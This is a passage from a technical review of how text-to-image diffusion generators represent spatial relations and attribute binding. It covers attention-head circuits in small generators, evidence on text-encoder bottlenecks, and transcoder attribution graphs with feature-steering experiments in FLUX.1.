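| Random, with positions | 92.8 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| Random, without positions | 89.9 | 85.9 | 41.5 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| T5 | 89.2 | 85.7 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | 90.0 | 80.6 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 78.2 |

The generator with T5 and the one with random vectors and positions both showed the right relation in nearly every picture that had the right two objects. Most of their errors were wrong or missing objects. However, the relation score is lenient and counts "above and to the right" as correct when the prompt says "above". On a strict score, both generators reached about 75%.

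Both also learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour goes with which shape, and finally the relation. The T5 version learned faster, with shorter gaps between the stages. The smallest generator with random vectors hardly learned relations and got 9% right.

The second row of the table gives the results without word positions. Because cross-attention ignores token order, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" then produce the same picture from the same noise. Four pictures fit this set of words, since either shape could be red and either could be on top. Choosing among them at random would give the right binding in half of the pictures with correct shapes and the right relation in a quarter, or about 43% and 21% of all pictures. The actual results are close to both numbers.

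A position code is therefore enough to make role swaps possible. The generator with random vectors learned what "above" means from the pictures alone, without a language model.

### One head for the place, another for the shape

Wang and colleagues investigated how this generator places the shapes by measuring how strongly each attention head linked groups of image positions (such as those showing the square) to groups of words (such as the relation words). For the first-named shape, the dominant head was the layer 2 head whose removal cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%.

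The head compares a code for each position $p$ on the canvas with the vector of the relation word:

$$s_p=(W_q\,\text{pos}(p))\cdot(W_k\,v_{\text{above}})$$

For "above", the score rises steadily from the bottom of the canvas to the top. Suppose it is 2 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row, and the five other words in "red square is above blue circle" score 0 everywhere. The attention weight on "above" is then 0.60 in the top row and 0.03 in the bottom row. The map for "below and to the right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

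The head is active from the first denoising step, when the canvas contains only noise, because its scores depend on canvas positions and not on what the generator has drawn. Its output adds a tag to the activations in the chosen region, marking where the first-named shape should go. In later steps, its attention concentrates on the shape forming there.

An attention head in layer 4 uses the tag. It is most active from step 4 to step 8 of 14 and links the image positions tagged for each shape to that shape's word, wherever the word appears in the prompt. The positions tagged for the square receive the vector for "square", and the square appears there. The generator gets information about which shape comes first only from the words' position codes, so the match between tag and word must depend on those codes.

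Removing this second head's contribution from the object words reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads had little effect. Most shapes were still correct, so shape information must also reach the canvas in other ways.

The researchers also checked that the two heads work in sequence. They added the first head's output to bare position codes and passed the result to the second head. The tagged positions attended to the word "square". Without the added output, no clear pattern appeared.

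This circuit would behave as a general relation should in a swap test. When "red square above blue circle" becomes "blue circle above red square", the relation word and its gradient stay the same, but the shape words change places, so the tagged region receives a different shape.

An SAE trained on this generator's image activations might not have a feature that looks like "above". After layer 2, the obvious feature to expect is one for "the first-named shape goes here", which would be active at the top of the canvas for "above" and on the left for "left of". Its top images would show only that some region contains a shape, so a person might name the feature after the region or the shape. The gradient comes from the head's weights, which an SAE trained on activations does not represent. Nobody has yet trained an SAE on these generators to test this.

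### A relation stored in another word's vector

The T5 version works differently. Wang and colleagues hid one word at a time from the cross-attention. Hiding the relation word made little difference, but hiding the second shape word lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%. T5 mixes information between words before the generator receives them, so in "blue circle is to the lower left of red square" the vector for "square" also contains the relation.

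To separate the parts, the researchers collected this word's vector from many prompts and fitted a sum:

$$v\approx\mu+v_{\text{shape 2}}+v_{\text{colour 2}}+v_{\text{shape 1}}+v_{\text{relation}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector, and each of the eight relations has one vector shared by all shapes and colours. The sum explains 73% of the variation in the T5 vectors. The second shape alone accounts for 37.5% and the relation for 12.1%. The generator passes the T5 vectors through a small network before cross-attention, and in that network's output the relation is the largest part, at 21.3%. A head in layer 3 turns the relation part into a gradient over the canvas, much like the relation head in the other generator.

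The researchers then steered with these vectors. They subtracted the part for "lower left" from the vector for "square" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved to the new arrangement and kept their shapes and colours. This is a fair test of steering because the edit doesn't specify a position on the canvas. The paper shows examples but gives no success rate.

This is encouraging for isolating concepts, because the relation is a direction that adds to the others, and an SAE can represent that kind of structure. The sum also has separate vectors for a square named first and a square named second, as in the slot scheme Wattenberg and Viégas described, so the word's vector can differ when the objects swap roles.

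But the researchers found these vectors by labelling every prompt with its relation and averaging over the labels. Their method also forces the eight relation vectors to add up to zero, which they say may distort them. They suggest SAEs as a way to find such vectors without labels. In the raw T5 vectors, an SAE with few features could reduce its error more by representing the shapes in detail than by representing the relations, since the shapes account for three times as much variation. The vectors after the small network look like a better place to search.

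The T5 version is also fragile. Adding "the" before the second object lowered relation accuracy from 81% to 50%, although the objects were still correct. Over a balanced set of prompts, the first shape should on average be neither left nor right of the second, but with the extra word it was 34 pixels to the left on a canvas 128 pixels wide. The added word changes the second shape's vector in a direction that overlaps with some of the relation vectors, so part of the change affects where the generator places the shapes.

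However, the training captions never had "the" in that place. Ordinary captions often do, so a generator trained on them would probably learn to ignore it.

### Is the text encoder the bottleneck?

Wang and colleagues found that the diffusion transformer learned a robust circuit when it received separate words with positions, and a fragile one when it received T5's mixed vectors. They infer that the text encoder could be what limits spatial relations in real generators, and that improving it might matter more than improving the transformer.

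The paper's CLIP version weakens the argument. It also gets the relation mainly from the second shape word, and hiding the relation word hardly affects it, but adding "the" did not lower its accuracy. So reading a relation from an object's word isn't necessarily fragile, and the problem may be specific to T5's vectors or to this training set.

CLIP's design helps explain why the second shape word matters there. *TIE* (2026), a method for improving generators that use CLIP, points out that each token in CLIP's text encoder receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "circle above square", the vector for "circle" can't contain information about "above", which comes later, but the vector for "square" can contain information about the whole phrase.

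CLIP loses information about relations when it summarises a sentence in one vector. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, trained a linear probe to identify the relation in captions like "A cup is on a table". They then changed one word, such as "on" to "beneath", and measured how often the probe predicted the new relation. It did so 7 percentage points more often than chance when trained on CLIP's summary vector, and 37 points more often when trained on word counts alone. For colours, the summary vector did almost as well as the word counts (31 points above chance against 33).

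The loss was smaller when the caption contained only the changed sentence, but the summary vector still scored only 52% as high as the word count on relations. Unsurprisingly, the relation word's own vectors identified the relation almost perfectly.

Garg and Shani also tested word order. A probe had to distinguish 1,280 captions from versions with the two objects exchanged, such as "mat on cat", and was right 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This is limited evidence about CLIP, because the probe could fail even if a vector recorded exactly which object came first. "Mat on cat" differs from an ordinary caption only in being implausible.

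Winoground is a better-known test of word order, in which a model must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in different orders. According to the review in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), models like CLIP do this only slightly better than chance. That result also depends on how the model represents the pictures.

Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 receive a vector for every token from at least one encoder, so a relation missing from the summary can still reach the image through those vectors.

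Removing context from the word vectors gives stronger evidence against the bottleneck. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vector with the average of its vectors in unrelated sentences where the word appeared at the same position. The averaged vector contains the word's meaning and its position in the prompt, but nothing about the other words. They gave these vectors to generators that had never trained on them. The table shows automatic GenEval scores in percent.

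| Generator | Text vectors | Two objects | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Full | 82.6 | 27.8 | 52.0 |
| | Word and place only | 77.5 | 23.8 | 49.8 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | Full | 90.4 | 31.6 | 54.8 |
| | Word and place only | 88.8 | 36.3 | 55.1 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | Full | 92.7 | 62.4 | 66.8 |
| | Word and place only | 58.9 | 55.8 | 49.5 |

The first two generators bind attributes about equally well with and without context, so they can use word order to match each colour to its object. Their position scores are less informative because they are low even with the full vectors, so removing context could not lower them much.

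FLUX.2 is the only one of the three generators that positions objects correctly most of the time, and it depends more on context than the other two. Without that context, it more often left out an object or put an attribute on the wrong one. Its position score fell by only 7 points, even though a picture must contain both objects to count as correct on position. Most of its ability to arrange objects therefore survives when the encoder supplies only words and their places. A full sentence representation helps it mainly to include every object and put attributes on the right ones.

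The older U-Nets failed when given averaged vectors. An automatic judge rated SDXL's pictures at least as good as its normal ones in 4% of cases, and Stable Diffusion 2.1's in 0.2%. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets rely on the encoder to interpret the sentence, while transformers do this themselves. But the U-Nets' pictures were unrelated to the prompts, possibly because averaged vectors are too unlike the ones these networks were trained on. If so, the failure is weak evidence about word order.

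A small U-Net and a small transformer, trained on the same pictures of two coloured shapes with T5 vectors, allow a fairer comparison. Without context, the transformer's pictures were at least as good as its normal ones in 68% of cases, and the U-Net's were in 26%. The captions used only "left of" and "right of", so a generator that ignored the relation would still be right about half the time. The 68% is therefore weak evidence that the transformer decoded the relation.

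PixArt-Sigma, the one large generator that Wang and colleagues examined, also fits poorly with their T5 circuit. It uses T5, but for the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", hiding the relation word did the most damage, and hiding the nouns had smaller effects. That is closer to the circuit for random vectors. This result comes from a single prompt, chosen because the generator did well on it. Only 8 of 30 object pairs gave relation accuracy worth analysing.

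Generators can also fail at relations when no language model is involved. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers of about 90 million parameters on computer-rendered images of spheres and cubes. A small encoder passed the colour, number or angle to the generator. In the test of spatial relations, the generator had to place a coloured sphere at one of ten angles around a brown one.

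The researchers trained the generators on every colour and every angle but left out some combinations of the two. The more combinations they left out, the worse the generators did on the missing ones. Spatial relations were the hardest to recombine, followed by counts and then colours. In this setting at least, the difficulty comes from the generator and its data, and a better language model would not remove it.

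### How generators combine coordinates

Earlier work studied how small diffusion models represent the position of a single object. In 2024, Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, trained a U-Net to draw a blurred dot at given coordinates $x$ and $y$. With 32 columns and 32 rows, a network could learn each of the 1,024 coordinate pairs as a separate case, or it could learn columns and rows independently, which requires only 64 cases. The second representation is called factorised.

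The U-Net's internal activations were largely factorised, with $x$ and $y$ represented in nearly perpendicular directions. But different values of $x$ were also nearly perpendicular to each other, so the network represented columns more like separate categories than like points on a line. It could combine a familiar column and a familiar row in a new pairing, but it performed poorly on columns that were missing from training.

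The training data had to include some combinations. In a version with crossing stripes, a network trained only on single stripes never learned to draw two at once, but one trained on all the single stripes and some crossings could draw the missing crossings. With single stripes in the training set, the number of examples the network needed grew in proportion to the width of the picture rather than the square of the width.

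If large generators represent position this way, an SAE would probably find features for particular parts of the canvas, as Tinaz and colleagues did in Stable Diffusion, rather than one feature for how far left something is.

Later work suggests that a factorised representation at one layer does not guarantee that the network can combine the factors freely in the picture. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave $x$ and $y$ as separate inputs to ordinary image decoders, not diffusion models. When the training set had no dots in the middle of the canvas, the decoders drew several dots at once there, apparently by overlaying memorised images. Their later layers had mixed the coordinates again. The decoders did much better when the researchers forced them to draw each coordinate onto the canvas before combining the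 two.

The form of the instruction also matters. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), a diffusion transformer learned all the unseen combinations of simple shape attributes when it received exact values. It failed on some when the values were rounded into categories or sometimes missing, and most often when they were both.

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) proposes that generators can combine concepts when each part of the picture depends only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the instruction. The paper describes its tests on SDXL as only suggestive. Spatial relations would be hard for this mechanism because the right place for one object depends on where another is.

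### What two shapes on a grey background cannot show

The relation head that Wang and colleagues found may not represent a relation between two objects. Its gradient for "above" favours the top of the canvas, wherever the other shape is. With only two shapes, a generator can satisfy every prompt by putting the first high and the second low. That rule doesn't determine where to put the square in "a circle above a square above a triangle", because the square has to be below one shape and above another. A direct test would be to fix the circle near the top of a partly finished picture and ask for a square above it.

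The two shapes also always differ in both form and colour, which makes them easy to tell apart. According to the published recipe, the shape named first in a training caption is always red, although some test prompts name the blue shape first. If the recipe is accurate, colour gave the generators a second clue to each shape's role during training. An experiment with random colours would show whether the circuits depend on it.

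Six ordered pairs of shapes and eight relations give only 48 arrangements, and the training set has up to about 200 pictures of each. The researchers did not leave any arrangement out of training to test whether the generator could still produce it. Their evidence that the circuit is general is that the heads behave the same way for different shapes.

Real photographs have regularities in where objects appear that these pictures lack. PixArt-Sigma tended to place some objects on one side regardless of the prompt, so a picture can satisfy "left of" even if the generator didn't use those words. Relations such as "inside", "holding" or "chasing" also depend on more than the positions of two objects' centres.

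Finally, the small generators have little need for superposition. Three shapes, two colours and eight relations make only 13 concepts, and the largest of these networks has 768 numbers in each activation, more than enough to give every relation its own direction. In a generator that draws thousands of things, a direction for "lower left" would overlap with many others, and the labels and averages that isolate it cleanly in the small generators might not do so.

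## Tracing context and relations in a large generator

If a relation such as "left of" lies in how features influence one another, a list of active features will not show it. In small generators, researchers could trace these influences by hand because a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks and can draw thousands of things, so tracing influences in it requires a more automatic method. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts one from research on language models and applies it to FLUX.1 Schnell, which generates an image in four denoising steps. This preprint provides the most direct evidence available on how features in a full-size generator depend on context and on each other.

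### Turning a layer into features

After attention, each block of FLUX.1 applies a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) to each position separately. One SAE before the MLP and another after it would give researchers features for its input and output. But thousands of non-linear neurons connect the two sets of features, so the effect of one feature on another would vary from input to input.

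A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the MLP. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output $y$ from the MLP's input $x$:

$$z=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training reduces the difference between $\hat y$ and $y$, with an L1 penalty on the activations $z$. Each feature reads one direction from the input and writes another into the output. If feature $s$ writes the direction $d_s$ and a later feature $t$ reads the direction $e_t$, the dot product $e_t\cdot d_s$ gives the strength of the direct link between the two features.

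Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of the first 16 blocks. The transcoders also take the denoising step as input, as in *TIDE*. Leaving out the step made little difference in the image stream, but in the text stream it either doubled the error or required several times as many active features.

At three blocks, the researchers also trained SAEs with the same design on the MLP's output. For the same number of active features, the transcoders were as accurate as the SAEs or slightly more accurate. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs at once, the finished images (in compressed form) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The replacement kept the overall composition and mostly changed textures, small objects and sharp edges.

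### Tracing one feature back to its sources

The researchers choose a target feature at one block, position and denoising step, then run the generator on a prompt and record what it computes. They hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values, replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add back the transcoder's error. The frozen network gives the same output as the original on this one input, apart from rounding errors. Earlier features now affect the target only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the target's score is a sum of separate contributions.

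The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,\big[(g_s\odot m)\cdot d_s\big]$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation and $d_s$ is the direction it writes. The block multiplies each number in the MLP's output by a factor in $m$, and $\odot$ denotes this elementwise multiplication. The gradient $g_s$ measures how the target's score changes with a small change in each number at the source's position. The expression in square brackets is a fixed weight for this prompt and step. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of product, an activation times a fixed weight, for models that take in images and produce text.

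Adding a constant $b_t$ and all the contributions gives the target's score before its threshold:

$$h_t=b_t+\sum_{\text{features}}A_{s\to t}+\sum_{\text{errors}}A_{s\to t}+\sum_{\text{inputs}}A_{s\to t}$$

The errors are what the transcoders failed to predict, and the inputs are the prompt's vectors and the noisy image. In an example with made-up numbers, the prompt is "a white stop sign" and the score is for an image feature for red. A text feature for "stop sign" with activation 4 and weight 1.5 contributes 6, and a feature for "white" with activation 5 and weight −0.4 contributes −2. If everything else adds up to zero, the score is 4, and the red feature is active even though the prompt asks for white.

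The researchers build an attribution graph by repeating this calculation for the most influential sources, then for their sources, and so on. Each graph takes up to 1,000 such calculations and about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100. To make the graph readable, they merge all positions of the same feature and drop weak nodes and links. This typically shrinks the graph for an image feature from about 10,000 nodes to about 300.

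Like pooling, merging positions can hide relations. If a feature supports the target at one position and opposes it at another, the two contributions cancel. The researchers therefore keep a map of where each feature was active, which a person can inspect.

The graphs explain text features much better than image features. On average, earlier features account for 84% of the sum for targets in the text stream and 46% for targets in the image stream. For image targets, error terms account for another 30%, and 12% comes directly from the inputs.

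To check the links against the original generator, the researchers removed single features from it and measured how other features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graphs' predictions averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. The graphs are therefore a useful but imprecise guide to which features matter.

### Testing the graphs on pictures

A graph ends at one feature, so it can't show how that feature affects the picture. To test this, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activations of selected features by a number $\alpha$ during generation. With $\alpha=-30$, an activation of 2 becomes −60. Most interventions changed a small group of features that respond to the same words.

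Multipliers this large can damage a picture whatever the feature represents, as Cassano and colleagues found with SAEs. In a reassuring control, the researchers multiplied by −30 two features that a graph had ranked as unimportant, and none of the 85 pictures changed. At least at that block, neither the large multiplier nor the switch to a transcoder was enough to alter the image.

In ten experiments, people labelled the results without knowing which features had been changed. They saw the prompt, the original picture and the altered one from the same starting noise, and answered a fixed question by choosing from a list. Three people labelled each picture in five of the experiments, with pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.71 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One person labelled each of the other five. A vision-language model then relabelled all ten, and every comparison kept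 its direction, though a few effects shrank considerably.

The blind labels make the outcomes more trustworthy, but the choice of cases was exploratory. The researchers looked at roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs and kept the graphs that suggested something to test. They say they never dropped a case because its intervention failed, and they report several failures. Still, the cases don't show how often a graph for a randomly chosen feature would lead to a successful intervention.

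A graph can add to what a feature's top images show. For example, two features in neighbouring blocks both respond to reflections in water and mirrors, and their activation maps look alike. The earlier feature was by far the largest source in the later one's graph, so the researchers expected the earlier one to represent reflection more narrowly. When suppressing the earlier feature removed or weakened a reflection, the surface of the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of 44 pictures, compared with 18 of 48 for the later feature. The vision-language model counted far fewer reflections as removed by suppressing the earlier feature (16 instead of 44), so the size of the difference is uncertain.

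### The prompt acts early

For 20 image features, the researchers made a graph at each of the four denoising steps and measured the share of attribution that came from the text stream. They later repeated this on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at similar noise levels. The table shows these shares in percent.

| Remaining noise | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
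|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.5 |
| About 75% | 28.6 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| About 50% | 11.1 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| About 25% | 5.4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |

The high share at the start is partly inevitable, because the image stream contains only noise. The share can be low at the end even if the prompt still matters, because the partly finished picture already reflects the prompt by then.

Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers suppressed the text features for "cat" on 12 prompts, with three starting noises each. This removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two. Anyone who wants to change a relation through FLUX.1 Schnell's text stream probably has to do so in the first half of the generation.

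The timing differs between generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text still supplies over a third of the attribution when a quarter of the noise remains. Much of the text's influence there comes directly from the prompt's vectors, not from features, so the graphs show less about what the text contributes.

### Two meanings of "bat"

A concept's graph can show which other concepts it depends on in a particular prompt. The graph for a text feature that responds to "baseball bat" contained sports and equipment features when the prompt was about baseball, but features for wings, Batman and darkness dominated when the prompt was about the animal.

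Mazur and colleagues divided the sources for "a baseball bat on a table" into concept features, which respond to the words "baseball bat", and context features, which respond to related words such as "batter", "hand" and "glove". Ranking features by their activation on "baseball bat" would miss the context features.

Suppressing the concept features had a different effect from suppressing the context features across 48 pictures. Without the concept features, the bat disappeared or another object, such as a ball, took its place in 45.8% of pictures, compared with 6.3% when only the context features were suppressed. Without the context features, people saw something shaped like a bat but no longer recognisable as one, such as a plain wooden stick, in 87.5% of pictures, compared with 27.1% when only the concept features were suppressed. Suppressing both groups left a recognisable bat in 2.1%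 of pictures.

The 87.5% figure depends heavily on who judges the images. With the vision-language model as judge, it was 37.5%, because the model still labeled many of the stick-like objects as bats. The human annotators agreed with each other much more than with the model, so their result is probably closer to what people would see. But a plain stick and a plain baseball bat look similar, so there is no clear line between the two.

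With the prompt "a bat", features for both the animal and the baseball bat were active, but the generator drew the animal from all five starting noises. On a set of ten prompts, amplifying the baseball context features produced the baseball meaning in 33% of cases at a strength of 30 and in 70% at a strength of 100. A meaning can therefore be present in the features without appearing in the picture, and a list of active features would not show which meaning the generator will draw.

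The graph for a watercolour feature contained features for steam, bright mixed colours, light haze and pastel shades, but none for the subject of the painting. Strengthening or weakening five of these features together changed the style of the example image but left the cat in it recognisable. The researchers present this only as an illustration, without blind labels.

### A dog feature with negative links to cats

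Links in a graph can be negative. The graph for a cat image feature included a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and lowers the scores of cat features. Mazur and colleagues interpret this text feature as a suppressor that keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this on 12 dog prompts, with three starting noises each.

| Change to the features | Strength | A cat appears |
|---|---|---|
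| Suppressor inverted | −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features suppressed | −60 | 1 of 36 |
| Dog features suppressed and suppressor inverted | −20 and −30 | 13 of 36 |

Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 pictures but almost never replaced it with a cat. Only the combination did that with any regularity. This fits the idea that a generator represents "dog" partly by what the concept excludes.

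This result doesn't show that the feature normally suppresses cats. Multiplying the feature by −30 turns its negative contribution to the cat features into a positive one 30 times as large, which may amount to adding "cat" directly. Setting the feature to zero would test its normal role better, because that would only remove its influence. The researchers also point out that the dog features had a different strength in the combined condition, so the comparison changes two things at once.

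### Why the stop sign stays red

FLUX.1 Schnell often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. One image feature responds to red areas on any object. In its graph for this prompt, positive contributions from text features that associate "stop sign" with red outweighed negative contributions from features for "white".

The researchers tried to correct this on prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate. Suppressing the image feature for red fixed only a minority of the pictures. Suppressing three of its sources in the text stream as well fixed 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt.

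Changing four features might work better than changing one, regardless of which features they are. The researchers therefore compared different ways of choosing the three companion features, using the three original prompts and five new ones. One person labelled all the pictures, 240 per condition. The table shows the results in percent.

| Companions to the red feature | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
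|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| None, red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph's advantage over co-activation, the second-best rule, was not statistically significant for the requested colour. Using the graph destroyed fewer objects, but the vision-language model found a difference of only 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.9, which was not significant either. Anyone with an ordinary SAE could choose features by co-activation, so the graph's practical benefit on this generator is modest. The researchers had also chosen the graph's features using the prompts on which they first succeeded, though they fixed the choice before making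 this comparison.

Nearly all the destruction in the graph condition came from one prompt, "A blue strawberry on a white plate". The strawberry was lost in all 30 pictures for that prompt, while about three objects were destroyed in the other 210 pictures. The researchers suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing the association also removes the fruit. If so, the features for "strawberry" and "red" are not separate enough to change one alone.

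The graph had a clearer lead on the other two generators, where only the vision-language model judged the pictures. Among prompts that FLUX.1-dev had originally drawn in red, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of cases and destroyed 7.2% of objects, compared with 62.7% and 31.3% for co-activation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 65.7% of cases but still destroyed 33.3% of objects, compared with 41.4% and 57.6% for co-activation.

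### "Left" and "right"

The spatial case comes closest to a test of relations. Around block 7 of the text stream, Mazur and colleagues found features for "left" and "right" that respond to these words regardless of which object they describe. They then made graphs for an image feature for red, using the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right" and a version where the house and the car trade places.

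The graph for red contained three features for "left" and none for "right" when the house was on the left, and the reverse when the house was on the right. Both prompts contain both words, but the links change with the roles, as the swap test requires.

In the activation maps, the "left" features were active on the whole phrase "red house on the left", not just on the location word. So by block 7, the vectors for "red" and "house" already carry information about where the house should go. The word for an object also carried the relation in small generators with T5. The maps suggest that the link forms through a location tag on the object's own tokens, similar to the slots that Wattenberg and Viégas proposed.

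This swap test used one pair of prompts and one starting noise. The location word describing the red object was also the one nearest to it, so the text stream might attach each location word to the closest noun. The prompt "On the left of the red house is a blue car" would test this, because "left" is closer to "house" than to "car" but describes the car.

The researchers tested steering on 16 prompts with five starting noises each. In the original pictures, the red object was on the left.

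| Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|
| "Left" × −10 | Red object in the right half in 39% |
| "Left" × −30 | Red object in the right half in 78% |
| "Left" × −10 and "right" × 10 | Red object in the right half in 85% |
| "Left" × 10 and "right" × −10 | Composition unchanged in 97.5% |

In this experiment, the generator has to turn the changed text into a new layout without being given a place on the canvas, unlike in experiments that add an object's features to a chosen quadrant. The 85% is therefore good evidence that the generator uses these features to place objects. The reverse change had almost no effect, as expected for an object that was already on the left.

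The measure counts only the red object, though. In the published example of the most successful intervention, the house moved to the right but the car stayed there, so both ended up on the same side. In that example, only the stronger suppression of "left" produced a mirror image. The paper does not give the share of pictures in which the two objects changed places, so 85% is not the success rate for reversing a relation.

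The method also works only within a narrow range of strengths. Changing the pair of features at a strength of 3 left the composition unchanged in 98.8% of pictures. A strength of 30 degraded 59 of 80 pictures beyond recognition, and a strength of 100 degraded 74.

The wording of the prompts also limits what the experiment shows. The prompts give each object its own location on the canvas, so "on the left" describes the house in much the same way as "red" does. A generator can follow such a prompt by attaching a location to each object, without comparing their positions. "A red house left of a blue car" requires a comparison, at least when the car is not in its usual place. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the generator binds locations to objects than that it has a general feature for "left of".

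Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable spatial feature in the image stream. They looked at about 2,000 of the almost 1.6 million features in the 32 dictionaries, so they may have missed some. It is also possible that none exists. If attention compares canvas positions with location words, as the relation heads in small generators do, the layout can follow the prompt without any image feature for "left".

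Some of the described features concern how things are arranged. In the text stream, one responds to phrases such as "stacked on each other" and another to "on both sides". In the image stream, one is active on hands gripping phones, remote controls or bottles. Another is active along the boundary between red areas and blue or green ones, whatever the objects are. These features respond to two things in contact, so they capture more than a feature for either thing alone would. But their descriptions come from the images and prompts that activated them most, and nobody has tested what steering them does.

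### Colours on the wrong object

Attribute binding fails when a colour leaks from one object to another. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of an image feature for blue contained a few text features for red. Their contributions were 10 to 100 times smaller than the main ones. The researchers suspected that these weak links cause leakage, so they amplified the red features to see whether the cup would turn red.

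The blue object turned red in 25% of the 80 pictures, and the surroundings turned red in 62.5%. This is weak evidence for the causal direction, which Mazur and colleagues consider clear. Multiplying features for red by 30 would probably make something in the picture red even if those features played no part in ordinary leakage. A direct test would be to suppress these features in pictures where a colour had already leaked and see whether the colour returned to the right object.

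In another example, turning a red apple blue took two interventions. With the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", suppressing the red features mostly gave a green apple, and amplifying blue features had no visible effect. Doing both gave a blue apple in three of five pictures. The researchers did not repeat this on a larger set.

### Numbers and negation

One image feature was more active when the image contained several objects, but its activation was about the same for three apples as for five. In the text stream, the word "one" activated features for "one" and "single". The word "five" activated a mixture of features for every number from two to eight, so the generator may represent five only as a rough quantity.

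The researchers amplified different number features on 16 prompts that each asked for five objects. Without amplification, the pictures contained 5.31 objects on average.

| Amplified number | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Amplifying the feature for a larger number always produced more objects, but never the exact number named. Amplifying "five" even moved the average away from five. The features put quantities in order but don't set the exact count, which could help explain why generators are poor at counting. However, all the prompts asked for the same number, and using one fixed strength may overshoot. A weaker intervention might change the averages but keep their order.

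The prompt "A room without a cat" depends on a relation between "without" and "cat". It activated a text feature that also responds to "empty", and the prompt's graph contained features for words such as "abandoned" and "no". Yet the cat was missing from only 7 of the 80 original pictures. Amplifying the emptiness features raised this to 10, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80.

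The text features suggest that the generator represented the absence of a cat, but this information had almost no effect on the pictures. Mazur and colleagues conclude that it does not reach the image stream. However, the features they found may represent an empty room in general rather than the absence of this particular cat. If so, the text stream might never have represented the relation either.

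A similar problem arose with the prompt "a bicycle with square wheels". The wording sharply reduced the score of a text feature for roundness, but the generator still drew round wheels. Suppressing roundness did not help, and amplifying image features for angular shapes only added square outlines around the round wheels.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The graphs treat attention weights as given, so they can show that information from "left" reached a red patch of the image, but not why that patch attended to the word. This is a serious gap for studying relations, because matching a place on the canvas to the correct words may be the step that makes a house appear on the left.

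Other researchers intervene on attention directly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) changes 300 of the 1,368 attention heads in FLUX during the first half of generation to restore objects and attributes that the image would otherwise lack. Without these changes, composition fails quickly as prompts grow, with FLUX scoring 0.81 on prompts with two objects and 0.18 on prompts with six. Combining such interventions with attribution graphs might show which features cause a head to attend to the wrong object.

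The graphs also stop after block 16. The remaining 41 blocks affect the final picture, and in 38 of them the text and image tokens share the same weights. Any relation computed only in these 41 blocks would be missing from every graph. The published *DifFRACT* weights include the transcoders and the SAEs used for comparison, so other teams can repeat the experiments or search the dictionaries for relations.

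*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) examined how FLUX.2, a newer generator, uses a reference image supplied with an instruction such as "draw a chair in this color". The instruction never named the property under study, so the generator had to take it from the reference.

They blocked one route at a time by preventing either the text tokens or the tokens of the new image from attending to the reference. The table shows the percentage of new images that then lacked the property, as judged by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7.

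| Tokens that could not attend to the reference | Colour lost | Style lost | Person's identity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86.2 | 97.3 | 45.6 |
| New image | 13.4 | 16.4 | 76.7 |

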